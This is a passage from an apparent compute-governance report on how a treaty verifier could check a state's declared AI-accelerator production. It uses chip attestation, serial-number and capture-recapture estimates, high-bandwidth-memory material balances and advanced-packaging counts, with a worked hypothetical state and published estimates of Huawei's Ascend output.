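| Huawei Ascend, current models | Yes, for the family as a whole | Not documented; presumably Huawei | No list of supported models |
| Huawei Ascend 910A | Research prototype | Chip vendor writes the device key | Needs modified firmware |
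| Cambricon, Hygon and others | To be established model by model | To be established | Silence may only mean that the chip can't reply |

Counting chips requires less of the hardware than many other proposals for verifying AI agreements, because each chip only has to prove which chip it is. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most, such as meters that record how much a chip computes, are also the least mature.

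### Who holds the root keys

Whoever controls the root key decides which devices count as genuine. Nvidia has this control over its own chips because it runs their certificate system. On one type of security chip in its systems, all certificates lead back to an Nvidia root, and Nvidia does not support certificates from anyone else. A treaty body therefore couldn't simply add its own certificates to those security chips.

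Documents for an Nvidia network switch describe a root certificate authority, an intermediate authority at headquarters and a separate issuing authority for each manufacturing facility. If a state's accelerators had the same arrangement, the certificates would show which facility issued each chip's identity, and the verifier could compare the totals for each facility with the packaging sites in the declaration.

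Outside companies tend to depend on the maker as well. Intel's attestation service, for example, checks evidence from Intel processors itself but forwards evidence from Nvidia chips to Nvidia. A foreign verifier could be more independent by checking the signatures on its own computers, using a copy of the root certificate and an up-to-date list of revoked certificates. It would need the maker's reference values only to judge the state of the software. Nvidia runs online services for both revocations and reference values.

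All these systems protect a customer against the operator of a data centre and assume that the chipmaker is honest. Dhar and colleagues, for example, treat the entire server as hostile and trust only the accelerator. A verifier can't rely on the chipmaker's honesty, because the state that made the declaration may control the chipmaker. The design is also hard to inspect from outside. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary and highly complex.

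Such a state could also issue certificates for chips that don't exist. Because it has already committed to its list, it would have to invent the false identities in advance and then keep answering challenges for them. This is possible, so the verifier needs an independent check that some of the replies come from real chips.

### Why declared chips stay silent

A chip that has never replied to an attestation request may not have been installed yet. Large buyers often take delivery before their buildings have power, and they keep spares to replace failed accelerators within hours. Avellar notes that location checks based on reply times provide little information about chips that are being shipped or stored.

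Some chips fail before anyone installs them. A chip that breaks after its first attestation stays in the count, so only earlier failures add to the number of chips that never attest. This makes a high failure rate a weaker excuse for missing attestations. If the state blames failures for 20,000 chips that never attested, it must be claiming that those chips broke in transit, during installation or in the first days of testing.

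Other chips work but fail attestation. Nvidia can repair certain Hopper accelerators by permanently disabling faulty memory channels, after which they run normally. According to Nvidia, the repair changes the chip's measurements, which older drivers treat as a failed attestation. The chip's identity and signature may still be valid, so the table above counts such chips provisionally.

Military networks are harder to check because many have no outside connection. The state could carry a disk of challenges in and a disk of signed replies out. The delay would prevent the verifier from working out where the chips were, but the replies would still show that the chips existed after the verifier issued the challenges. An armed force might still object, because the replies would reveal how many accelerators it had and which software they ran.

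Finally, the state or a thief may have diverted the chips to a secret data centre or sold them abroad.

Suppose the invented state gives the following account of its 80,000 silent chips.

| Group | Accelerators | Possible evidence | Lower limit if the verifier confirms this group too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested | 920,000 | Valid replies | 920,000 |
| In stores | 30,000 | A random sample, powered up and challenged | 950,000 |
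| Failed before first reply | 20,000 | Repair records and the dead chips themselves | 970,000 |
| Unexplained | 30,000 | None so far | No change |

The lower limit stays at 920,000 until someone checks the state's explanations. A video tour of the warehouse would cost less than a visit, but Avellar warns that video is easier to stage and that a cheat could now generate it with AI. Switching on stored chips to answer a challenge is better evidence, provided the verifier picks which ones.

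The 30,000 unexplained chips, 3% of those declared, are not evidence of undeclared production, because a state that wanted to hide chips would leave them out of its declaration.

### Following a batch month by month

A single annual total mixes chips that have just left the factory with chips that have had a year to be installed. To separate them, the verifier can group the declared identities by production month and track how many in each group have attested over time.

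The table shows three of the invented state's monthly batches. The figures are cumulative, so each chip appears from its first reply onward.

| Batch | Declared | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80,000 | 12,000 | 52,000 | 72,000 | 76,000 (95%) |
| April | 84,000 | 12,600 | 54,600 | 75,600 | 79,800 (95%) |
| May | 90,000 | 13,500 | 45,000 | 54,000 | 55,500 (62%) |

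The March and April batches follow the same curve. The May batch starts like them, but falls behind by the third month and adds almost no new attestations after the sixth. If it had reached 95%, 4,500 of its chips would not have attested, but 34,500 haven't. The excess of 30,000 equals the number of chips the state can't explain. If every other batch reached 95%, all the unexplained chips are from the May batch.

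This is far more useful than the annual figure, because the verifier can now ask about one month's output and check that month's entries to see which packaging plant the silent chips came from. A single large military order, a faulty production run or a stolen shipment could produce this pattern, and each would leave different records. If the same 30,000 silent chips had been spread evenly over the year, slower installation everywhere would have been the more likely explanation.

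The curves also give an early warning. By August the verifier could see that only 50% of the May batch had attested, compared with 65% of earlier batches at the same age. It could ask about the shortfall while the shipping records were still recent. But slow installation in one month is common enough that a single low reading shouldn't count as a violation.

### Estimating a total from serial numbers

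Sometimes the verifier sees only a few chips, for example when most of a state's chip models can't attest. The Allied method for estimating German tank production, mentioned in the previous section, was made for this situation. It works if the maker numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on without gaps, and if the observed numbers are a random sample.

Let *k* be the number of products observed and *m* the highest serial number among them. The estimated total is

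*m* + *m*/*k* − 1.

A random sample of serial numbers tends to spread evenly over the whole range, so the gap between the highest observed number and the true top should be about the same as the average gap between neighbouring observed numbers, roughly *m*/*k*. The formula adds one such gap to the highest observed number, with a small correction because serial numbers are whole numbers starting at 1.

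Suppose Plant 2 of the invented state numbers its accelerators in sequence, and the verifier has collected 60 of them. The highest number is 480,000. The average gap between numbers is 480,000 ÷ 60 = 8,000, so the estimate of total production is 480,000 + 8,000 − 1, or about 488,000. The typical error is also about 8,000. If the plant had made 505,000, there would be about a 5% chance that 60 randomly chosen chips would all be numbered 480,000 or lower.

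The verifier then compares this estimate with the declaration. If the state declared 490,000 accelerators for Plant 2, the figures agree. If it declared 470,000, one chip numbered 480,000 would contradict it without any statistics. If it declared 600,000, the chance of all 60 chips being numbered 480,000 or below would be less than two in a million, so the verifier would suspect that the declaration was inflated.

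A state can legitimately scramble its chip numbers to keep its yields secret, which would defeat this method. The verifier might still find a readable sequence in board serial numbers or warranty records, but the numbering often restarts for each product or plant.

### Estimating a total from chips found twice

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second group and count how many have marks. If a tenth of the second group are marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

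For accelerators, the first "catch" is the 920,000 chips that attested. Suppose the verifier then obtains the identities of 500 chips at random by some other route, such as repair shops and second-hand sales, and finds that 450 of them have attested. That is 90%. If attested chips make up 90% of all chips, the total is

920,000 × 500 ÷ 450 ≈ 1,022,000.

The second group of 500 chips is too small to establish that 22,000 accelerators went undeclared. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 995,000 to 1,055,000, which includes the declared million. If the declaration were exactly right, 8% of all chips would not attest, and the verifier would expect 40 such chips among the 500. Finding 50 or more would happen about 6% of the time. If the verifier had 5,000 chips and found that the same 90% attested, the range would narrow to about 1,013,000 to 1,032,000, which excludes the declared million.

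Even then, the sample might not be representative. Chips in repair shops are more likely to have failed before attesting, so they would make the estimate too high. Chips seen through large cloud companies would tend to make it too low, because those companies probably attest more often than other owners. The verifier can reduce these errors by estimating separately for each chip model and type of owner.

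### When the producer chooses which chips the verifier sees

Neither method works if the producer controls which chips can be sampled. Suppose the invented state makes 200,000 extra accelerators, bringing the true total to 1,200,000. It numbers them in a separate series and locks them in a closed military site. They never attest, and none reaches a repair shop or a market.

The verifier still has 60 chips from Plant 2 with a highest number of 480,000, and still finds 450 attested chips among 500, so the two estimates remain 488,000 and 1,022,000. The tank estimates worked because the Germans could not choose which of their tanks the Allies captured, but a state that hides accelerators chooses which of its chips the verifier can sample.

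Collecting more of the same evidence doesn't solve the problem, though it can appear to. Suppose the verifier checks 500 chips from the open market and finds every one in the declaration. If undeclared chips circulated as freely as declared ones, this result would limit them to about 0.6% of all chips, or around 6,000, with 95% confidence. But the 200,000 chips in the closed site don't circulate at all, so the sample provides no evidence about them.

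These estimates are therefore most useful for finding mistakes and leaks. They can show that a state keeps poor records or that someone is stealing chips from its supply chain.

### Contradictions in the replies

The replies can also prove a declaration false without any estimate, most clearly when a valid reply comes from a chip that isn't on the list. A state that hides chips would try to prevent this, but it might not control every request. Makers built attestation so that customers could check rented hardware before trusting it with their data. If the state rents out undeclared chips, any customer who requests a signed report has evidence that the verifier could later use. To prevent that, the state would have to keep the chips away from such customers or switch attestation off, and either choice would make the chips less valuable.

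Other contradictions involve chips that are on the list:

- A chip with the status "scrapped" sends a fresh reply.
- A chip replies before the date of its final test.
- The hardware model in the reply is more powerful than the model in the declaration.
- Two accelerators claim dies from the same position on the same wafer.

Any of these could be a clerical error, and a list of a million entries will almost certainly contain some. The verifier should ask the state to explain each case, and should watch for patterns.

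If the state has declared how many working dies each wafer produced, attestations can also be checked against those figures. Suppose it declares that 42 dies worked on the earlier hypothetical wafer, which has room for 60. If accelerators with dies from 45 different positions on that wafer later attest, at least three more dies worked than the state declared. It may have understated its yield to set good dies aside.

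The test requires readable wafer positions, which the state may have scrambled. The state could instead give each wafer a random label, but it would then control which label each die received and could assign surplus dies to wafers that were below their declared totals. A state that left whole wafers undeclared would also pass, because those wafers would have no declared total to exceed.

A few unlisted chips can be evidence of a much larger omission. Fabs commonly process wafers in lots of 25. At 42 working dies per wafer, a lot yields 1,050 dies, enough for 525 of the invented state's two-die accelerators. If five unlisted chips turn up and all their dies come from one lot, the state most likely left the whole lot out of its declaration, and the verifier should ask about all 525 accelerators.

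## Counting high-bandwidth memory

A state can keep a hidden accelerator from ever attesting, but the accelerator still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The upper limit on production therefore depends on how many HBM stacks the state could obtain, and that number is hard to determine.

### How a memory maker builds a stack

The dies in an HBM stack hold the same kind of memory as ordinary computers, called DRAM. Making a stack goes roughly like this:

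1. A fab forms memory circuits on a wafer. The dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies, so fewer fit on each wafer.
2. Machines etch narrow vertical holes in each die and fill them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry data and power between the layers.
3. A grinder thins the wafer to about 50 thousandths of a millimetre while a carrier supports it.
4. The plant cuts the wafer into dies and sets aside those that fail their tests.
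5. It places 8 or 12 dies on a base die, which connects the stack to the outside, and joins the layers with tiny solder bumps.
6. It tests the whole stack. The industry calls one that passes a known-good stacked die.

The leading foreign memory makers do all of this themselves. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) describes a different arrangement in China, where packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to make the vias and stack the dies. The wafers come from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest DRAM maker. This split helps a verifier who can get records from both sides, because the wafers CXMT ships should match those the packaging company receives.

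### Why finished stacks are a better unit than wafers

One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer had a 95% chance of working and joining properly, 66% of 8-layer stacks would pass the final test, and 54% of 12-layer stacks would. Anyone who estimates the number of finished stacks from wafer counts has to guess these losses.

The assumed yield matters a great deal for Chinese memory. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report from October 2026, puts CXMT's yield for HBM3E at only 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% for SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. HBM3E is the generation that brings in most of the industry's HBM revenue. Both yield figures come from unnamed sources, and the report doesn't make clear whether the yield refers to single dies or finished stacks.

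Suppose a fab starts 100,000 wafers in a year, each wafer has room for 480 memory dies, and each stack uses 8 dies. With no losses, each wafer would give 60 stacks. The table uses reported yields as if they covered the whole process, and its other numbers are invented.

| Overall yield | Working stacks | Accelerators with 8 stacks each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200,000 | 150,000 |
| 30% | 1,800,000 | 225,000 |
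| 70% | 4,200,000 | 525,000 |

With the same number of wafers, CXMT's output would be 50% higher at the top of its reported yield range than at the bottom. If its yield matched SK Hynix's, it would make more than three times as many stacks as at a 20% yield.

Timing causes errors just as large. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT's HBM production would grow from 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. It treats the 30,000 as the rate reached in December and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. These adjustments cut its estimate of what Huawei could build from Chinese HBM in 2026 by a factor of four. A simple calculation gives roughly the same factor. Twelve months at 30,000 would be 360,000 wafers, but if production rose steadily, only about 100,000 would be started early enough to end up in accelerators finished in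 2026.

Counting finished stacks avoids both problems, because the losses have already happened and the delay is shorter. Stacks also tend to be sold by one company to another, and the seller's invoices should match the buyer's receipts.

### How many stacks an accelerator carries

To estimate the number of accelerators from a count of memory stacks, the verifier needs to know how many stacks each accelerator model uses. The model's total memory capacity isn't enough to determine this, because stacks come in several sizes. An HBM3E stack typically holds 24 GB with 8 dies or 36 GB with 12, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

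Huawei's AI products differ in the number of memory stacks and the type of memory they use, as well as in capacity. The 910C has 128 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and eight stacks, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. The newer 950DT has four stacks, but it can have more memory than the 910C and moves data faster. Huawei's *Atlas 300I Duo Inference Card User Guide* describes a card with two AI processors that uses LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, instead of HBM.

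| Model | HBM stacks | Memory | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 8 | 192 or 288 GB | Epoch AI for the stacks; capacity calculated from 24 and 36 GB stacks |
| Huawei 910B | 4 | 64 GB | Calculated from Epoch AI's capacity and its 16 GB stacks |
| Huawei 910C | 8 | 128 GB | AI Frontiers; Tom's Hardware |
| Huawei 950DT | 4 | 96 or 144 GB | Epoch AI |
| Huawei 950PR | Disputed, possibly 0 | 112 or 128 GB | See below |
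| Huawei Atlas 300I Duo (card) | 0 | 48 or 96 GB of LPDDR4X | Huawei |

Huawei's product page for a server lists eight 950DTs with 768 GB in total, or 96 GB each, which supports the existence of the smaller version. This version is more likely to have shorter stacks than to be a 144 GB chip with one defective stack switched off, a possibility Epoch AI considered. Switching off a stack would leave 108 GB and a quarter less bandwidth, but Huawei gives both versions the same bandwidth. Both versions therefore probably use four stacks.

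Sources report two memory capacities for the 950PR, and both are correct because the chip comes in two versions. Peddie's *Huawei’s Ascend 950 AI processor* gives the 128 GB that Huawei first announced, while TrendForce's coverage of the March 2026 launch gives 112 GB. Lockwood, in *Ascend 910*, found both in a Huawei white paper, one version with 32 processing cores and 128 GB and the other with 28 cores and 112 GB. The Atlas 350 card, on sale since March, uses the smaller version, and journalists who took the card's specification as the chip's reported 112 GB.

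The smaller version has seven-eighths of the larger one's memory, bandwidth and cores. Huawei could get this result by switching off one eighth of a flawed chip or by leaving off one of eight memory modules. A verifier needs to know which, because a chip with a disabled module has still used eight modules, while a chip with one left off has used seven. The verifier could find out only by opening some chips.

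It would also settle what the modules are. Huawei markets the 950PR's memory as its own HBM, under the name HiBL 1.0. Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies, and partly because the bandwidth is half that of the 910C for the same capacity. Neither piece of evidence is conclusive, and Epoch AI allows that CXMT may have designed a hybrid for Huawei.

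### The fewest stacks that would do

Dividing spare stacks by 8 gives the right upper limit only if the state's hidden accelerators have the same design as its declared ones. In the earlier example, suppliers had delivered 8,800,000 stacks, enough for 1,100,000 of the invented state's accelerators at 8 stacks each. The declaration accounts for 8,000,000 of those stacks. The remaining 800,000 would be enough for 100,000 undeclared accelerators with 8 stacks each, or 200,000 with 4 each.

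An accelerator with four stacks can be powerful, since Huawei's 950DT has four and is one of the company's best. Two stacks might be enough for some work. Two 36 GB HBM3E stacks would provide 72 GB of memory and up to about 2.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, which is less memory than the Atlas 350 has but more bandwidth. With two stacks each, 400,000 accelerators could be built from the 800,000 spare stacks.

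The verifier should divide the number of spare stacks by the smallest number a useful accelerator could carry. Negotiators would define "useful" in the agreement. For example, if the agreement covers only accelerators with at least 64 GB of memory and the largest available stack holds 36 GB, the smallest number is two. A later 72 GB stack would reduce it to one, so negotiators would have to revisit the figure as stack capacity grows.

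Counting each type of stack separately helps keep the limit from becoming too high to be useful. The foreign stacks that China stockpiled in 2024 were mostly older 16 GB HBM2E stacks, which Epoch AI points out don't fit the 950DT. A verifier could reasonably divide the number of these stacks by the larger number needed per chip in an HBM2E design, while watching for a new design made to use up the stockpile.

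Inspectors also need to check how many memory stacks declared accelerators contain. If the invented state declared 8 stacks per accelerator but fitted only 7, it would free 1,000,000 stacks, enough for 125,000 more accelerators with 8 each. Every declared chip could still produce an attestation. An inspector who opened a few dozen randomly chosen chips would very probably notice a shortfall on that scale.

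### The stack balance

To find out how many spare stacks could be in hidden accelerators, the verifier draws up a material balance:

stacks used in accelerators = opening stock + imports + domestic output − closing stock − losses − other uses

"Other uses" covers exports, test samples, and other products that need fast memory. Losses are mostly stacks that a packaging plant ruins during final assembly. The table applies the balance to the invented state.

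| Item | Stacks | Who holds the figure | Independent of the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | +400,000 | Accelerator makers and warehouses | No, though suppliers' old sales records give a check |
| Imports | +2,800,000 | Foreign memory makers, distributors, customs | Yes for legal sales; smugglers keep no open books |
| Domestic output | +6,000,000 | Memory makers and stacking plants | No |
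| Closing stock | −500,000 | Accelerator makers and warehouses | No |
| Losses | −400,000 | Packaging plants | No, unless the plant is abroad |
| Other uses | −200,000 | Makers and buyers of other products | Partly; foreign buyers can confirm exports |
| Available for accelerators | 8,100,000 | | |
| Needed for the declaration | 8,000,000 | | |
| Unexplained difference | 100,000 | | |

The unexplained stacks would make 12,500 accelerators with 8 each, or 25,000 with 4. These estimates depend on three deductions, and the state supplies the figures for nearly all of them. If the verifier accepted none, 1,200,000 stacks would be unexplained, enough for 150,000 accelerators with 8 each or 300,000 with 4. To calculate the upper limit, the verifier should therefore make only the deductions that someone has confirmed by counting the stored stacks or examining the scrap.

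The figures that raise the limit are easier to get from outsiders, at least for imports. SK Hynix had 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by The Standard. With the help of South Korea and the United States, a verifier could get sales records for almost all foreign HBM. These suppliers are independent of a Chinese declaration, but one that had sold to a forbidden customer through a distributor would have its own reasons to leave out the sale.

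Domestic output is the largest item in the hypothetical balance and the hardest to confirm. A state that can falsify its accelerator count can presumably have its memory makers falsify their output figures to match.

The records must also cover the same dates. The invented state uses about 22,000 stacks a day, so if one plant closes its books five days later than another, the balance can shift by 110,000 stacks, more than the whole unexplained difference. The closing stock must include stacks on the packaging line, which have left the warehouse but are not yet in a finished accelerator.

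### China's supply in late 2026

For China, most entries in this balance are estimates. The United States announced restrictions on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024. Patel and colleagues say that suppliers had until 31 December to comply, and that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in those weeks. They put Samsung's total deliveries to China at 11.4 million stacks and all suppliers' deliveries at 13 million.

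Accounts differ on what the ban covers. Patel and colleagues say it applies to anything more advanced than HBM2E, while Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* says the United States bars all three big makers from selling HBM into China. If some HBM2E is still legal to sell there, the imports line can't be assumed to be zero, even without smuggling. The export licences would show which account is right.

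Epoch AI used a material balance to estimate how many stacks Huawei had left. It assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. In late 2024 and 2025, the company made about 300,000 910Bs with 4 stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with 8 each, which together hold 6.08 million stacks. Epoch AI also assumes that only 80% of packages work, so production would have used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 350,000 8-stack packages, of which 280,000 would work.

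That is a best guess, and an upper limit would be much higher. If all 13 million stacks had gone to Huawei and none had been lost, 6.92 million would have remained at the start of 2026, enough for 865,000 910Cs. Huawei probably has far fewer, because other Chinese companies needed HBM too. But a verifier can't rule out the higher figure until someone shows where the other stacks went.

Epoch AI estimates that HBM smuggled into China in 2026 could supply another 80,000 950DTs, though it calls the figure highly speculative. It looked at CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung chips that are alleged to have sold restricted HBM to China. It treated their unusually high revenue as smuggling income and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte. That price may well be too low, since Reuters' sources say that HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price. At three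 times the assumed price, the same revenue would buy enough memory for about 27,000 950DTs.

Domestic output was still small in late 2026. CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected to begin limited production by the end of the year. In tests, the new memory performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* covered an August 2024 report that the company was already mass-producing HBM2, an older generation. More than two years later, Tom's Hardware wrote that no Chinese company could make HBM in volume, so press reports that production has "begun" are a poor basis for a count.

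Company filings don't provide the missing information on Chinese HBM production. CXMT's prospectus for its July 2026 Shanghai listing mentions no HBM project. Tongfu reportedly made HBM samples with CXMT, but its filings mention only packaging ordinary DRAM and flash memory. A smaller company, XMC, has since early 2024 been building a line to make 3,000 HBM wafers a month, but nobody has confirmed that the line produces anything.

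CXMT is also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware reports a capacity of about 30,000 "units" a month but doesn't define the unit. If a unit is a stack, the plant could finish 360,000 stacks a year, enough for 90,000 950DTs. If it is a wafer, the yields in the invented example above would give 4.3 to 6.5 million stacks a year.

The figure of 30,000 a month seems much more likely to refer to wafers than to stacks. The plant will cost at least $2.5 billion, while 360,000 stacks of 24 GB would bring in about $130 million a year at Epoch AI's $15 per gigabyte. At that rate, the plant would need 19 years of revenue to cover its construction cost. The figure also matches the number of HBM wafers that SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to start each month. Only CXMT can confirm the unit, but a verifier setting an upper limit would have to assume wafers anyway.

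Huawei says it has two kinds of HBM of its own but doesn't say who makes them. AI Frontiers suggests CXMT, or Huawei itself with partners. If the dies come from CXMT, a verifier who counts both companies' output will count the same stacks twice and set the upper limit on chip production too high. The more dangerous mistake is to set it too low, which will happen if the dies come from an undisclosed plant and the verifier misses them. To avoid both errors, the verifier needs to know which plant stacks the dies.

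### Estimates of Ascend output from memory

Several analysts have used memory supply to estimate how many Ascend accelerators Huawei can make. They had the same problem as a verifier working from outside, although none of them was testing a declaration.

| | Patel and colleagues | AI Frontiers | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable Chinese HBM stacks in 2026 | About 2 million | About 4.9 million (7 million at 70% yield) | About 1.2 million, by calculation |
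| Stacks per accelerator | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Share going to Huawei | All | Covers AI chips in general | 75% of CXMT's and all of XMC's |
| Accelerators from Chinese HBM | 250,000–300,000 | About 600,000 | About 240,000 |
| Accelerators from foreign HBM | Very few without smuggling | Not in the estimate | About 510,000 |
| Accelerators without HBM | Not in the estimate | Not in the estimate | 750,000 |

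Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI assume different numbers of HBM stacks per accelerator, so the近 match between their estimates for China, about 250,000 and 240,000 accelerators, is a coincidence. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use the four-stack 950DT, so its 240,000 accelerators would need 960,000 stacks. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 and assumed the eight-stack 910C. If they had assumed four stacks, their 2 million stacks would have been enough for about 500,000 accelerators.

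AI Frontiers reports a supply of 7 million "dies", but its arithmetic works only if these are stacks, because 7 million × 70% yield ÷ 8 stacks per accelerator is about 610,000 accelerators. If they were single memory dies, with eight in each stack, there would be enough for fewer than 80,000. The 70% yield also looks high compared with the 20% to 30% that Reuters later reported, at which 7 million stacks would supply 175,000 to 262,500 accelerators. The actual yield could be higher than Reuters reported, because AI Frontiers expected mostly HBM3, which may be easier to make than HBM3E.

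The totals are further apart. Patel and colleagues expected fewer than 1 million Ascends in 2026 unless more foreign HBM arrived, and perhaps as few as 300,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million. Most of the gap comes from the 750,000 accelerators without HBM, and most of the rest comes from foreign stacks that Patel and colleagues expected to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's range is also wide, with Huawei making a little under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 at the median and 6% at the extreme.

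Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. This is limited confirmation, because half of the total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, and only the other half rests on a count of HBM. Epoch AI's estimate is also not independent of the one by Patel and colleagues, who work at SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, and its stockpile figure matches theirs. An error in SemiAnalysis's research would affect both estimates.

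Even a memory count this rough can help a verifier decide what to investigate. The plan that Gulf News reported for 2026 included 600,000 910Cs, which would need 4.8 million stacks. Epoch AI's figures leave enough memory for about 430,000 chips. If Huawei declared 600,000, the verifier would want to ask where at least 1.36 million more stacks had come from, and might find an uncounted stockpile or smuggling route.

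### Converted lines and recovered stacks

A memory maker can raise its HBM output without building a new fab. CXMT's three fabs can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM would take up less than 9% of the company's capacity in 2026. CXMT has used the same generation of process technology for ordinary memory and for the HBM3 samples it sent to Huawei. If it moved another 10,000 wafers a month to HBM, at a 20% yield and the 60 possible stacks per wafer used earlier, it would make an additional 1,440,000 stacks a year, enough for 360,000 accelerators with four stacks each.

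A fab converted from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory would look the same from outside, but its owner would need machines that make vias and plants that stack dies. Patel and colleagues said in 2025 that CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its ordinary lines, but they considered it inevitable that it would. They added that CXMT could still buy advanced via-making tools from Japanese suppliers. A verifier could take sales of those tools as a warning, and could count high-bandwidth memory better at the stacking plants than at the fabs. But any packaging company with the right machines could do the stacking, so the verifier would have to watch the whole packaging industry.

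Finished stacks can also come from other products. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis write that the American ban covers loose HBM, but exporters may still ship a chip with HBM attached if its computing power is below a set limit (SemiWiki's *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?* reproduces the passage). They describe how CoAsia and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that carried HBM. They believe this trade has stopped, but other sellers could copy it. If a customs form lists such chips as processors, their memory won't appear in the imports line, so the verifier has to count the stacks inside every imported chip.

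A state usually gains nothing by taking stacks off a working accelerator to build another one, but it does gain if the donor is broken, obsolete or too weak to count under the agreement. An old 910B, for example, has four stacks. If the accounts record those stacks as used up in the year Huawei made the chip, the state can reuse them years later without their being counted as supply. In a strict balance, the verifier would keep counting every stack until someone had confirmed its destruction. It isn't clear how many stacks survive removal and reuse, so for the upper limit the verifier would have to assume that all of them do.

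### Accelerators without HBM

A state can also avoid HBM altogether by building accelerators with LPDDR. Makers produce so much LPDDR for phones and many other devices that its supply sets no useful limit on the number of accelerators. CXMT already makes plenty of it.

Accelerators that use LPDDR have drawbacks. The Atlas 300I Duo moves about 0.4 terabytes of data per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Patel and colleagues consider LPDDR unsuitable for the methods used to train the leading language models and for running models at large scale. Huawei intended the 950PR for processing a user's input to a model, which needs more calculation and less memory traffic than generating the reply. A state short of HBM could use LPDDR accelerators for such work and save its HBM for the rest, as Epoch AI thinks Huawei is doing.

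An agreement could exclude slower accelerators and count only those with HBM. That would suit the memory count, but it would leave out the 950PR, which has the same logic dies as the 950DT. If the agreement includes accelerators without HBM, the verifier needs a different upper limit for them, based on their packages or logic dies.

Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's published plans that the company will use LPDDR in its main accelerators later this decade. But relying on counts of high-bandwidth memory would give a state a reason to switch to LPDDR, and it might accept slower accelerators if nobody could count them.

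Some designers want to bond memory directly onto the processor, and Tom's Hardware reports that PieceMakers is pursuing this approach. It could overcome much of LPDDR's speed problem, because data would pass across the whole face of the die instead of only its edges. Huawei has argued for the same idea, but it doesn't plan to stack logic dies in an Ascend until 2030, and putting memory on top of them would be a further step. Such an accelerator would have no separate HBM stacks to count. Its memory might go straight from the DRAM fab to the plant that bonds it to the processor, and the verifier would again have to estimate from wafers and yields.

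## Counting advanced packages

The verifier's other upper limit comes from advanced packages, and packaging plants keep different records from fabs and memory makers.

### How dies and memory become one package

The best-documented method is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which TSMC uses for nearly all high-end accelerators outside China. TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) and Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Capacity Constraints*, describe the main steps, which run roughly as follows:

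1. TSMC makes a wafer of interposers. An interposer is a thin slab that does no computing and only carries dense wiring between the dies on top of it.
2. Machines place logic dies and HBM stacks on each interposer and join them to it through microscopic solder bumps.
3. The plant cuts the wafer into separate units.
4. It bonds each unit to a substrate, a larger base with the connections to the server's circuit board.
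5. It tests the finished package.

A part beside the logic die isn't always memory. Nvidia's H100 has room for six stacks, but the 80 GB version uses five, and a blank piece of silicon can fill the sixth place for structural support. If an inspector counted six stacks in each of a million such accelerators, the total would be a million too high, and a million spare stacks could go unnoticed.

The original design uses a solid silicon interposer only 0.1 mm thick, which may crack at larger sizes. A newer version, CoWoS-L, instead has small silicon bridges embedded in a wiring layer. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) found CoWoS-L in Nvidia's B200.

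### What there is to count

| Item | Relation to accelerators | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Interposers | Usually one each | Some packaging methods don't use them |
| Substrates | One each | The packager may hold a large stock |
| Assembled packages | One each, before final test | Includes packages that fail |
| Rejects | Subtracted from assembled packages | Someone has to confirm that they are really dead |

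Intel's rival method, EMIB, embeds a silicon bridge in the substrate and needs no full-size interposer, so a verifier who counted only interposers would miss every accelerator packaged that way. Substrates are a safer unit to count, particularly if the packager buys them from a foreign supplier whose sales records the verifier can see.

Epoch AI allows about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing. The invented state would therefore have roughly 150,000 unfinished packages at any time, so the package count should use the same cut-off as the declaration, which is final test.

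Logic dies can wait much longer before packaging. In 2023 Nvidia ordered many wafers well before it needed them, and TSMC stored them almost finished until the packaging lines had room. Patel and colleagues explain that TSMC keeps such wafers on its own books and can record a sale only when it completes them. A state could build up a similar stock that would not appear in any package count. If the memory and packaging capacity were available, it could turn those dies into accelerators within about two months.

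### From interposer wafers to accelerators

If the verifier knows only how many interposer wafers a plant processed, it can estimate output like this:

accelerators = wafers × packages per wafer × assembly yield

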